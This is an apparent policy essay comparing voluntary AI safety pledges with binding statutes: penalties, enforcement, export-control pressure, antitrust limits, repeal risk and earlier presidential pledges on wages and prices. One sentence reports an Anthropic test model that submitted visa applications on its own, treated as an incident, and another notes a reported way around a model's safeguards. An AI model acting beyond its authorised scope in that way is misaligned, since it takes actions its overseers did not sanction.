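The complaint does not mention the 2023 commitments, even though OpenAI promised in them to test its models. The broken promise about computing power appears only in the background facts, not in the state's list of deceptive statements. Florida's lawyers probably thought a parent was much more likely to have relied on an advertisement about teenagers than on a promise about research. They made little use of a promise with a number in it, so they would probably make even less use of one worded with "should". On September 28, the attorney general asked for a temporary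 injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The states filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that they shared lawyers and used long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those states made against Meta, which settled in August. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). These cases don't seem to involve any White House pledge either.

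Some plaintiffs can sue without showing that a company broke a promise. Duball reported that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under California's law against computer hacking. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has argued that existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after harm has occurred, according to The News International.

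### What breaking a statute can cost

The laws written for frontier models carry very different penalties. The last column of the table shows the penalty under each law for a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it | Share of a $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court | 0.002% |
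| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, in court | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

A company of this size takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 1,500 times as large as California's. New York's legislature passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments cut both by 90%. California's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish a model report breaks the law without risking this fine.

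Suppose the $50 billion company could gain $200 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. Under the EU's maximum fine, the company would expect to lose money by skipping them if it thought it had more than about a 13% chance of having to pay. In California, a single fine would take back only 0.5% of the gain, even if the company was certain to be caught. The state could allege several violations at once, perhaps for a missing report, a false statement and a failure to follow the company's own safety framework, but it would need 200 violations to cancel the gain.

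A company can face more than fines. A lawsuit can force it to hand over embarrassing documents, which customers and other plaintiffs may then use. The European Commission can also order it to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost far more than a fine.

Older laws may expose AI companies to larger penalties than SB 53 does. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation with no overall limit, so 400 violations can cost a company $1 million, as much as one violation of SB 53. If a Florida court counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. Judges have a lot of discretion and would be very unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives a company a strong reason to settle.

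The chance of enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 yet, and its November 2026 suit against OpenAI cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. New York cannot bring a case under the RAISE Act before January. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026 and has not yet fined one.

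The EU's record on privacy shows that large fines are possible in Europe, but they may be slow and well below the maximum. Its General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue. Five years later, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, which was then a record but only about 1% of its annual revenue. Governments also sometimes don't enforce a statute for political reasons.

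### Pressure without a law

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on early government access to frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order uses the word "voluntary" in both of its main provisions and rules out mandatory licensing. The site added that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and that courts would have blocked any attempt to do so.

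Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, until July 1, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger.

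Other companies could learn from this. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed this to pressure from the administration. The government reportedly finished the access framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". An October analysis in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also called the result licensing in practice.

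Nobody had found that Anthropic broke a pledge, so the ban did not punish a broken promise. It also did not make clear to other companies which promises they had to keep. A supporter of pledges could still welcome the ban, because companies that fear the Commerce Department have a reason to cooperate. In August, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for making such reviews more predictable, with an administrative trigger such as computing power, tests for dangerous abilities and a way to update the criteria.

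In October, according to Curi, a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force announced a "mandate" for the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. It is unclear what law, if any, would let the force punish a company that refused. But its co-chair, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the FTC, which is investigating two of the companies, so those two would probably hesitate to refuse.

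Courts place some limits on this kind of pressure, especially when it affects speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban books, so the distributors were formally free to ignore it. The Supreme Court still held that the practice was unconstitutional censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's veiled threats.

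The court applied the same idea in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's top insurance regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case continue. They held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not use threats of official action to suppress views they dislike. To tell persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

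These cases would help a company that the White House had threatened into blocking certain political answers from its chatbot. They would help much less if officials had pressed it to accept an auditor or pay for a power line, since neither is mainly about speech. Congress also exempted most decisions under the main export control law from the usual court review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it might be reluctant to sue a government that controls its exports and buys its products. Even a plaintiff with a good claim may not recover damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an appeals court held that the New York regulator was immune from the NRA's damages claim.

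A licensing statute could also violate the First Amendment if courts treated a model's output as speech. But Congress could reduce that risk by writing clear standards, short deadlines and quick court review into the law, protections a company doesn't get when it gives in to a phone call from the White House.

### When rivals agree on standards

A company may face legal trouble for keeping a pledge as well as for breaking it. The Accord's signatories are competitors that have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and encouragement from the White House does not create an exception.

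The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In the mid-1930s, large oil companies arranged to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from driving down prices. They argued that federal officials had known about and approved the purchases. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions anyway. Congress had set up a procedure for exempting industry agreements from antitrust law, but the companies had not obtained an exemption, and informal approval from officials did not replace one.

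Most of what the Accord describes is probably lawful. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared safety standard against any harm to competition, and a common way of testing for biological risks should pass easily. An agreement to delay new models or limit their abilities would be much riskier legally, because it resembles a deal to restrict output. Good intentions might not make it lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

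A friendly Justice Department might decide not to prosecute, and can tell companies so in advance. But its promise would not bind state attorneys general, or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses and generally have four years to sue. Companies that relied on one president's encouragement could therefore be taken to court under the next.

A statute can remove this risk by requiring every developer to run the same tests, so that the companies don't need to agree on anything among themselves. Congress can also exempt particular agreements. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials must supervise the companies' meetings. The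 federal government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but it does not appear to have done so for the Accord.

Antitrust law lets companies lobby together for a statute, as the Supreme Court has held since 1961. If the six signatories privately agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they could face claims for triple damages. But they could safely join in asking Congress for a law that made every developer wait.

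## Whether pledges and laws outlast the president who made them

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The companies' voluntary 2023 commitments outlasted the mandatory order, at least on paper, because only the companies could withdraw them.

It is less clear how much of the pledge was left. A pledge's text can outlast every official who oversaw it. A company can also keep a promise after removing it from its website, or stop keeping one that is still posted.

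### The 2023 commitments after Biden

Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Developers no longer had to report their safety tests to the government, and the Commerce Department never finished its proposed regulation to make such reports routine. Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to look for actions taken under Biden's order that they should undo.

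The White House pages about the 2023 commitments also disappeared on inauguration day. This was routine, since each new administration starts with an empty website, and anyone can still read the commitments in the National Archives' copy of the old one. But Biden had never appointed a formal monitor for the commitments, and the officials who negotiated them left with him. Nobody in the Trump administration appears to have taken over their work or asked the signatories for a progress report.

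It is unclear whether the pledge is still in effect, and nobody is responsible for deciding. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A signatory could argue that this happened in August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, or in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Another could reply that neither law covers all eight commitments, or that the companies meant federal regulations.

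Anthropic's website gives the best record of what one signatory did with the text. In November 2024, the site had a page about the company's voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2024, archived copy). In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that the 2023 commitments were missing from that page, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Biden's later pledge on image-based sexual abuse was still there. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still followed the 2023 commitments and was working on a fix.

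The 2023 commitments were back in the August 2025 version of the page, where Anthropic (2025) listed them fourth among eight sets of promises. But they appeared only in that list at the end, while the sections on testing, security and public reports linked the company's practices to the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul promises. Anthropic still listed the pledge after EU duties for general-purpose models had started earlier that month, so it apparently did not think those duties had ended the pledge.

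A company's own web page matters legally as well as symbolically, because a promise on its current website is much better evidence of deception than one in the National Archives. The FTC would struggle to show that an archived promise misled anyone in 2026.

Many of the promised practices continued. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described testing by its own staff and outside experts, work with the government's testing office, and a report with each new family of models. But by then the company had legal reasons to do some of this, and it had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and other rules, so these practices are weak evidence that the pledge still had any effect.

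Other signatories were less consistent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company clearly breached the 2023 commitments, which set no deadline for reports and were ambiguous about which models they covered. Blaming the change of president for these lapses would also require more evidence, since OpenAI had reportedly rushed its tests of GPT-4o while Biden was still in office.

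A company can abandon a safety promise for reasons unrelated to who is president. Futurism reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its own safety policy, to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. The company had made this promise in 2023, separately from the White House pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that commitments by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." By this account, Anthropic dropped the promise because of the competitive pressure that supporters of statutes worry about.

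### Who watches over the Accord

On the day of the Accord, Trump said he would consult with industry and then name someone in the coming days to oversee it, Rugaber and colleagues reported. Five days later, on October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

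The Super Intelligence Force has a broad mandate to coordinate federal work on AI so that America keeps its lead, and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The same officials therefore have to promote the industry and protect the public from it. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

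Trump presented the force as a sequel to the Accord, beginning his post with "Following the Historic White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). A more practical link came later in October. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the Accord (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). They are the closest thing the Accord has to the overseer Trump promised.

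Congress did not create the Super Intelligence Force. A president can form a task force without a statute, but cannot give it new power over private companies that way. The force has to rely on laws that its members' agencies already enforce, such as, for Ferguson's FTC, the ban on misleading consumers. That seems to be the plan, since Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force was focusing on current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

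The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological dangers, and "model control and accountability". Stan, citing Bloomberg, noted that the officials did not discuss new legislation or regulation that day.

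The force's early work concerned incidents more than the Accord's audits. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build the system AI developers will use to send the government the incident reports the force has demanded. The system could be more useful than the Accord, which does not require companies to tell the government anything.

As of early December, the working group does not appear to have published anything about whether the signatories have hired auditors or what would count as a proper audit. Trump's proposed committee of about ten people does not seem to exist, unless he meant the force.

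All of this depends on Trump and the people he has appointed. He or his successor could dissolve the force in a day, or let it stop meeting. SB 53, by contrast, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports whoever is governor. Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor may care less about AI safety, but companies will still have to file the reports unless the legislature changes the law.

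### Why statutes are hard to repeal

Repealing a federal statute takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The same obstacles have kept Congress from passing an AI safety law, but they would protect such a law from repeal once it passed.

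The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, shows how hard it can be for a new president to undo a statute. In 2017, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and they had promised for seven years to repeal the law. They used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate, but the last version of their bill failed there by 49 votes to 51.

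Yet Congress weakened the law a few months later by cutting the penalty for not having health insurance to zero. The requirement stayed in the statute, but nobody had to pay for ignoring it. A future Congress could weaken an AI law in the same way, by cutting its fines or its regulator's budget.

Some statutes also have an expiry date. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, lapsed on October 1, 2025, because Congress had not renewed it. Congress restored it about six weeks later. Opponents of an AI law with an expiry date could end it just by blocking its renewal.

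### A law the president did not enforce

The TikTok law shows that a president can suspend a statute in practice. In April 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025. Otherwise, companies such as Apple and Google could no longer offer the app, nor could companies such as Oracle host it. The House passed the bill 360 to 58, the Senate passed it 79 to 18, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline.

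ByteDance did not sell TikTok by the deadline. On January 20, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified that a sale was well under way, and Trump did not. He extended the delay with four more orders by late September, and the ban went unenforced for a year.

Still, the companies did not ignore the law. It set penalties of up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok said it had about 170 million American users:

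$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

No court was likely to award that much. But a company that saw a 1% chance of paying it would have faced an expected cost of $8.5 billion. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a future administration could have sued over violations that Trump had excused. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for 25 days and restored it only after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured them in writing that they would not be punished. In later letters, Bondi said she was giving up the government's claims for good, though it is doubtful that she had the power to.

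In January 2026, ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture led by American and allied investors, keeping a stake of just under 20%. Some critics doubt that the deal fully satisfies the law, because ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company. The statute produced something like the sale Congress wanted, but a year late and on terms the president chose. A pledge would be very unlikely to have persuaded ByteDance to give up control.

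An AI law is easier to neglect if only one official can enforce it. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given this power to state attorneys general as well as the federal government, so a president could not have suspended enforcement alone.

### Laws that start late

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. It addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk, and covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and users would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users would have had to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026.

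Colorado legislators could not agree on how to revise the state's AI law. In August 2025, during a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget, they postponed it to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, so companies never had to comply with the original duties. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mostly on telling people when a system has influenced a decision about them and letting them challenge that decision. Polis was governor throughout, and his party controlled the legislature, which shows that a law can lose much of its content without a change of government.

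The European Union has also postponed part of its AI Act. Companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to face strict requirements from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to move the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026 as planned.

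Both laws were most vulnerable between passage and their start date. Before a law starts, companies can see what compliance will cost them, but nobody has benefited from the protection, so few people will fight to keep it. SB 53 avoided most of this danger because it took effect only three months after Newsom signed it. The SAFE AI Act would be much more exposed, because most of it would start 18 months after becoming law. If it became law in June 2027, those parts would take effect in December 2028, a month before the next president's inauguration.

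Some delays are sensible. A company can't follow a technical standard that doesn't exist yet, and a badly drafted law may deserve to be replaced before it does harm. But lobbyists have an incentive to call every law unready, and a legislature that has postponed a deadline once will find it easier to do so again.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption can override even strong state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and supporters failed again in late 2025 when they tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

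Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In his December 2025 order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. The administration still had to win in court or persuade states to back down. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

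In April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Legislators replaced the law the next month. They had been trying to rewrite it for two years, so the lawsuit may have sped up the change without being the main reason for it.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a federal framework that would override many state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by early December, and all three of the main bills on frontier models would keep stronger state laws in place. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. But preemption is still possible, because it is what many companies and Republicans most want in exchange for supporting a federal law.

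Companies can also challenge a law under the Constitution. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive AI-made election material. One conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the other restricted too much speech.

Courts can also block laws that require companies to publish information. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A company could make a similar argument against SB 53's safety frameworks, though it would be less likely to succeed if judges regarded the frameworks as plain facts about a product. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, while xAI's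 challenge to it continued. No court appears to have blocked any part of SB 53.

### What it takes to end each measure

Comparing the repeal of a statute with a president losing interest in a pledge would be misleading, so the table separates the text, its enforcement or oversight, and a company's own promise.

| What ends | Who must agree | How long it takes | Whether the public would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
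| One company's promise | That company | A day | Only if the company announces it or somebody checks |
| White House oversight of a pledge | The president | A day | Perhaps not, if officials simply stop meeting |
| An executive order | The president | A day | Yes, because the revocation is published |
| Enforcement of a federal statute | The president, if only federal agencies can enforce it | A day | Yes, if the president announces it. Otherwise perhaps not for years |
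| A federal statute | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | Usually months or years | Yes |
| A state statute | Both chambers and the governor in most cases, or Congress through preemption | Colorado's first delay took about a week in a special session | Yes, though few people follow state legislatures |
| Part of the EU AI Act | The Commission must propose the change. Parliament and enough member governments must approve it | About six months from proposal to agreement for the delay | Yes |

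A president can stop enforcing a federal statute as quickly as he can stop monitoring a pledge. While that president is in office, the statute may protect the public no better than the pledge. State laws offer some protection against this, because a president has no control over a state attorney general.

A statute that one president stops enforcing is much easier for the next to revive than a pledge. The new administration can resume enforcement on its first day and can often pursue violations committed in the meantime. To revive the 2023 commitments, a new president would have to persuade each company to accept them again, and the companies could ask for weaker terms or refuse.

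The public is also more likely to notice when a statute ends than when a pledge does, because legislators have to vote in public and opponents have time to organize. When the 2023 commitments disappeared from Anthropic's page, a small watchdog group noticed because the company had listed all its promises in one place. A signatory that never published such a list could abandon a promise without deleting anything that a watchdog might notice.

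## Earlier presidential pledges on wages, prices and jobs

Presidents were asking companies for promises long before AI. Herbert Hoover asked employers not to cut wages, Franklin Roosevelt asked them to shorten the working week, and Lyndon Johnson asked them to send less money abroad. Jimmy Carter asked for smaller pay and price rises, and Donald Trump, in his first term, asked for more job training. All five campaigns are over, so we can see how long the promises lasted. Economists have also tried to estimate what some of them changed.

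### Hoover and wage cuts

On November 21, 1929, less than a month after the stock market crash, Hoover met at the White House with the heads of about two dozen large companies, including Ford, General Motors and U.S. Steel. He asked them not to cut wages. That afternoon he asked union leaders not to demand raises. Both groups agreed, and the press called the result "Hoover's Truce". Two weeks later Hoover made the same request to more than 400 business leaders.

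The promise was vague about whether it covered hourly or weekly pay. Companies took it to mean hourly pay and openly cut hours, which Hoover encouraged as a way to share the work. *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013) reports that the average week at U.S. Steel fell from 46.2 hours to 34.4 by December 1930. A worker on the same hourly wage would have lost about a quarter of their weekly pay without the company breaking its promise.

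The companies kept their promise on hourly wages for a long time. Rose (2010), in *Hoover's Truce*, found the date of the first wage cut for 13 of the 23 companies at the November meeting. Only one cut wages before October 1931, 26 months after the economy peaked. In the previous slump, most companies had waited about 14 months. After U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel announced cuts in 1931, many other steel companies soon followed.

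Economists disagree about how much of this was Hoover's doing, and about how much it mattered. Ohanian (2009), in *What - or Who - Started the Great Depression?*, argues that companies agreed to hold wages in exchange for Hoover's protection from unions. They kept that promise while prices fell, so by late 1931 real hourly pay in manufacturing had risen by more than 10%. Ohanian's model suggests that Hoover's program had by then reduced the country's output by about 18%.

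That figure depends heavily on the assumption that wages would stay high permanently. Ohanian notes that output fell by only about 4% in similar models where the rise in wages was temporary. The model also assumes that Hoover caused the high wages, and doesn't test whether companies would have cut them sooner if he had never asked.

Rose tests this by comparing companies that met Hoover in November with other large companies. Those that met him waited nearly three months longer to cut wages. But the difference is no longer statistically significant when Rose allows for differences between industries, and it shrinks by more than half without four companies that cut wages very early. Big employers also generally waited longer. In a survey from the time, companies with more than 10,000 workers made their first cut in November 1931 on average, compared with May or June for smaller ones. Rose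 found no sign that industries with more representatives at the larger December conference held wages longer.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Rose can detect an effect only if it was stronger at companies that attended. If Hoover's campaign persuaded employers across the country through the newspapers, as Rose says is possible, the companies that attended would have behaved much like the rest. But there is little evidence that promising the president in person made a company behave very differently from its competitors.

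It is also unclear what the companies feared. Neumann and colleagues doubt that employers worried much about unions, which were weak at the time, but think they may have feared new labor laws from Hoover and Congress. That would fit the bargaining model of pledges, in which companies make promises to avoid something worse.

### Roosevelt and the Blue Eagle

Roosevelt's campaign began with a much clearer threat of legislation. In April 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week, which many of his officials thought too extreme. In June Congress instead passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which each industry would write a binding code on wages, hours and competition. The codes were slow to arrive, so on July 24 Roosevelt asked every employer to sign a temporary promise, the President's Reemployment Agreement.

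Signing was voluntary. Employers who signed agreed to pay a minimum wage, usually about 40 cents an hour, to limit the working week, typically to 35 hours in factories, and to let workers bargain collectively. In return they could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and the government urged consumers to buy only from businesses that had one. Hugh Johnson, who ran the program, said losing the emblem would be "a sentence of economic death".

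Employers rushed to join, as the economist Jason Taylor describes in *Buy Now! Buy Here!* (2007). The White House received 10,000 telegrams of support the day after the announcement, and almost 149,000 New York City employers had signed by August 11. Johnson claimed that by November 96% of commercial and industrial firms had signed or come under a code.

The idea was to spread the available work among more people. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers who each work 43 hours a week. If it limits them to 35 hours and still needs 43,000 hours of work, it must employ about 1,229 people, or 23% more. But if the new minimum wage makes labor more expensive, the owner may decide to pay for fewer hours.

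*Work-sharing During the Great Depression* (Taylor, 2011) estimated that shorter hours under the President's Reemployment Agreement created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months, but that higher hourly wages offset close to half of this gain. The industry codes that replaced the agreement then eliminated most of the remaining gain. *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions* (Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2024) found that employment rose by about 24% in the month after the limit on hours began.

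This is the best evidence from the five campaigns that a presidential request can quickly change what companies do. The timing makes it more convincing, because the average manufacturing week had been getting longer before the agreement, reaching 42.9 hours, and then fell to 33.8 hours by November.

Compliance didn't last, partly because the government took so long to punish anyone. It had no procedure for taking away a Blue Eagle until October 1933, when a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, became the first to lose one. In December the compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned in frustration. It estimated that only 30% of local firms were following the rules, though most still displayed the emblem. Over the life of the 1933 act, officials received 155,102 complaints about the agreement and the codes, but only 564 cases reached the courts.

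Taylor and Klein (2008) concluded in *An Anatomy of a Cartel* that firms at first overestimated the chance of being punished for breaking the industry codes, and stopped complying once they learned how low it was. The emblem also lost its value. About half of the newspaper advertisements in Taylor's sample carried it in the fall of 1933, but the share then fell steadily.

Henry Ford never signed the car industry's code. His company already paid more and worked shorter hours than the code required, so he said that following it would mean having to "live down to it". Historians think he mainly objected to opening his books and recognizing unions. Ford kept its share of the market without the Blue Eagle emblem, and federal agencies quietly bought its cars despite an order that should have prevented it. The emblem was a poor guide to how a company treated its workers, since Ford exceeded the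 rules without it and some firms in Lincoln broke them despite having it. For the same reason, the absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the Accord's signatories is weak evidence of how carefully they test their models.

### Johnson and investment abroad

In February 1965, more dollars were leaving the United States than were coming in, and foreign governments could exchange the dollars they held for American gold. Johnson asked several hundred large companies to each improve the balance between the money they sent abroad and the money they brought home by 15% to 20% in the first year. They could do this by exporting more, bringing profits home sooner, postponing a foreign factory or borrowing the money for it in Europe. The Commerce Department collected reports from the companies but had no penalties for those that missed their targets. The Federal Reserve ran a similar program for banks.

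The country's overall payments deficit roughly halved in 1965, but the money that American companies sent abroad for direct investment rose from about $2.3 billion to about $3.5 billion, so the administration asked for tighter limits on investment. The deficit grew again in 1967, partly because of the Vietnam War, and on January 1, 1968, Johnson made the limits on companies mandatory.

Lyndon Johnson limited companies' foreign investment under an existing law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and a national emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War. Companies that broke the rules risked fines, and their executives risked prison. Richard Nixon later relaxed the limits and ended them in 1974.

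The change from voluntary to mandatory limits was unfair to companies that had cooperated, because the government based each company's quota on what it had invested in 1965 and 1966. In Britain and Japan, for example, the quota was 65% of the average for those years. Suppose two companies had each planned to invest $100 million a year in Britain. If one cut this to $60 million because the president had asked, and the other ignored him, the first would get a quota of $39 million and the second $65 million.

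A future AI law could repeat this mistake by requiring every developer to improve on its own earlier safety record, which would be hardest for the companies that had already done the most. Congress could avoid this by setting the same standard for every developer, or by measuring improvement from a baseline before the pledge.

The voluntary program's effect is hard to judge. American companies kept expanding abroad but paid for more of it with money borrowed in Europe. This helped with the immediate shortage, as Johnson had asked, but may not have changed the companies' plans for foreign factories very much.

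### Carter and inflation

In November 1978 Carter ordered the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a small White House agency, to set voluntary standards for the whole economy. Pay was to rise by no more than 7% a year. Each company was to raise its prices half a percentage point more slowly than it recently had, so a company whose prices had been rising by 6% a year could raise them by 5.5%. From the start, the council would penalize companies that didn't comply by publishing their names.

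A company also had to certify that it was following the standards to get a federal contract worth more than $5 million. If the council found that it wasn't, the agency could cancel the contract and bar the company from future work. The rule made exceptions for products essential to national security or public safety that nobody else could supply, for companies that might not survive the penalty, and for those that agreed to comply and cut the contract price. Officials expected the rule to cover about $50 billion in contracts.

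Labor unions sued, arguing that the president had no power to impose the rule. The Justice Department's *Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949* (1978) had advised that a law on government purchasing gave him that power. The unions won the first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Fed. of Labor v. Kahn* (1979), in which the judge pointed out that the government might have to reject the lowest bidder and pay more.

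Three weeks later the appeals court reversed this by six votes to three, in the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The majority reasoned in three steps:

1. The purchasing law lets the president set policies that make government buying economical and efficient.
2. If contractors hold down their prices and wages, the government will probably pay less overall, even if it sometimes has to turn down a low bid.
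3. Nobody has a right to a government contract, so a company remains free to ignore the standards and sell to someone else.

The third step mattered because the law that established the council had a provision stating that the law did not authorize mandatory wage and price controls. The majority called Carter's program a "halfway measure" that this provision did not cover. It also warned that the ruling did not "write a blank check" for the president, because the ruling relied on the close connection between the standards and government savings.

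Judge George MacKinnon dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the purchasing law to tidy up the government's own buying and that Carter was using it to impose "sub rosa controls" on the whole economy. He had reason to question how voluntary the standards were, because many companies could not easily give up federal work.

The legal victory did little for Carter's campaign against inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 9% in 1978 and 13% in 1979. The 7% limit on pay increases became hard to defend when prices were rising so much faster, and the administration loosened it. Carter had also proposed giving workers who accepted the limit a tax rebate if inflation exceeded 7%, but Congress never passed the proposal. Ronald Reagan ended the program nine days after taking office in January 1981.

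Rising inflation doesn't prove that the standards failed, since oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution and inflation might have been even worse without the standards. But Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, looked for an effect in 1980 and could discern none. The council's own assessment suggested that the program had slowed pay rises somewhat.

### Trump and training places

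Companies were much happier to sign Trump's Pledge to America's Workers, launched in July 2018, in which each promised a number of training opportunities over five years. The first 23 companies and trade groups promised about 3.8 million. Trump's daughter Ivanka, then a White House adviser, led the campaign. By 2020 more than 400 organizations had promised over 16 million opportunities, roughly one for every ten people in the American labor force.

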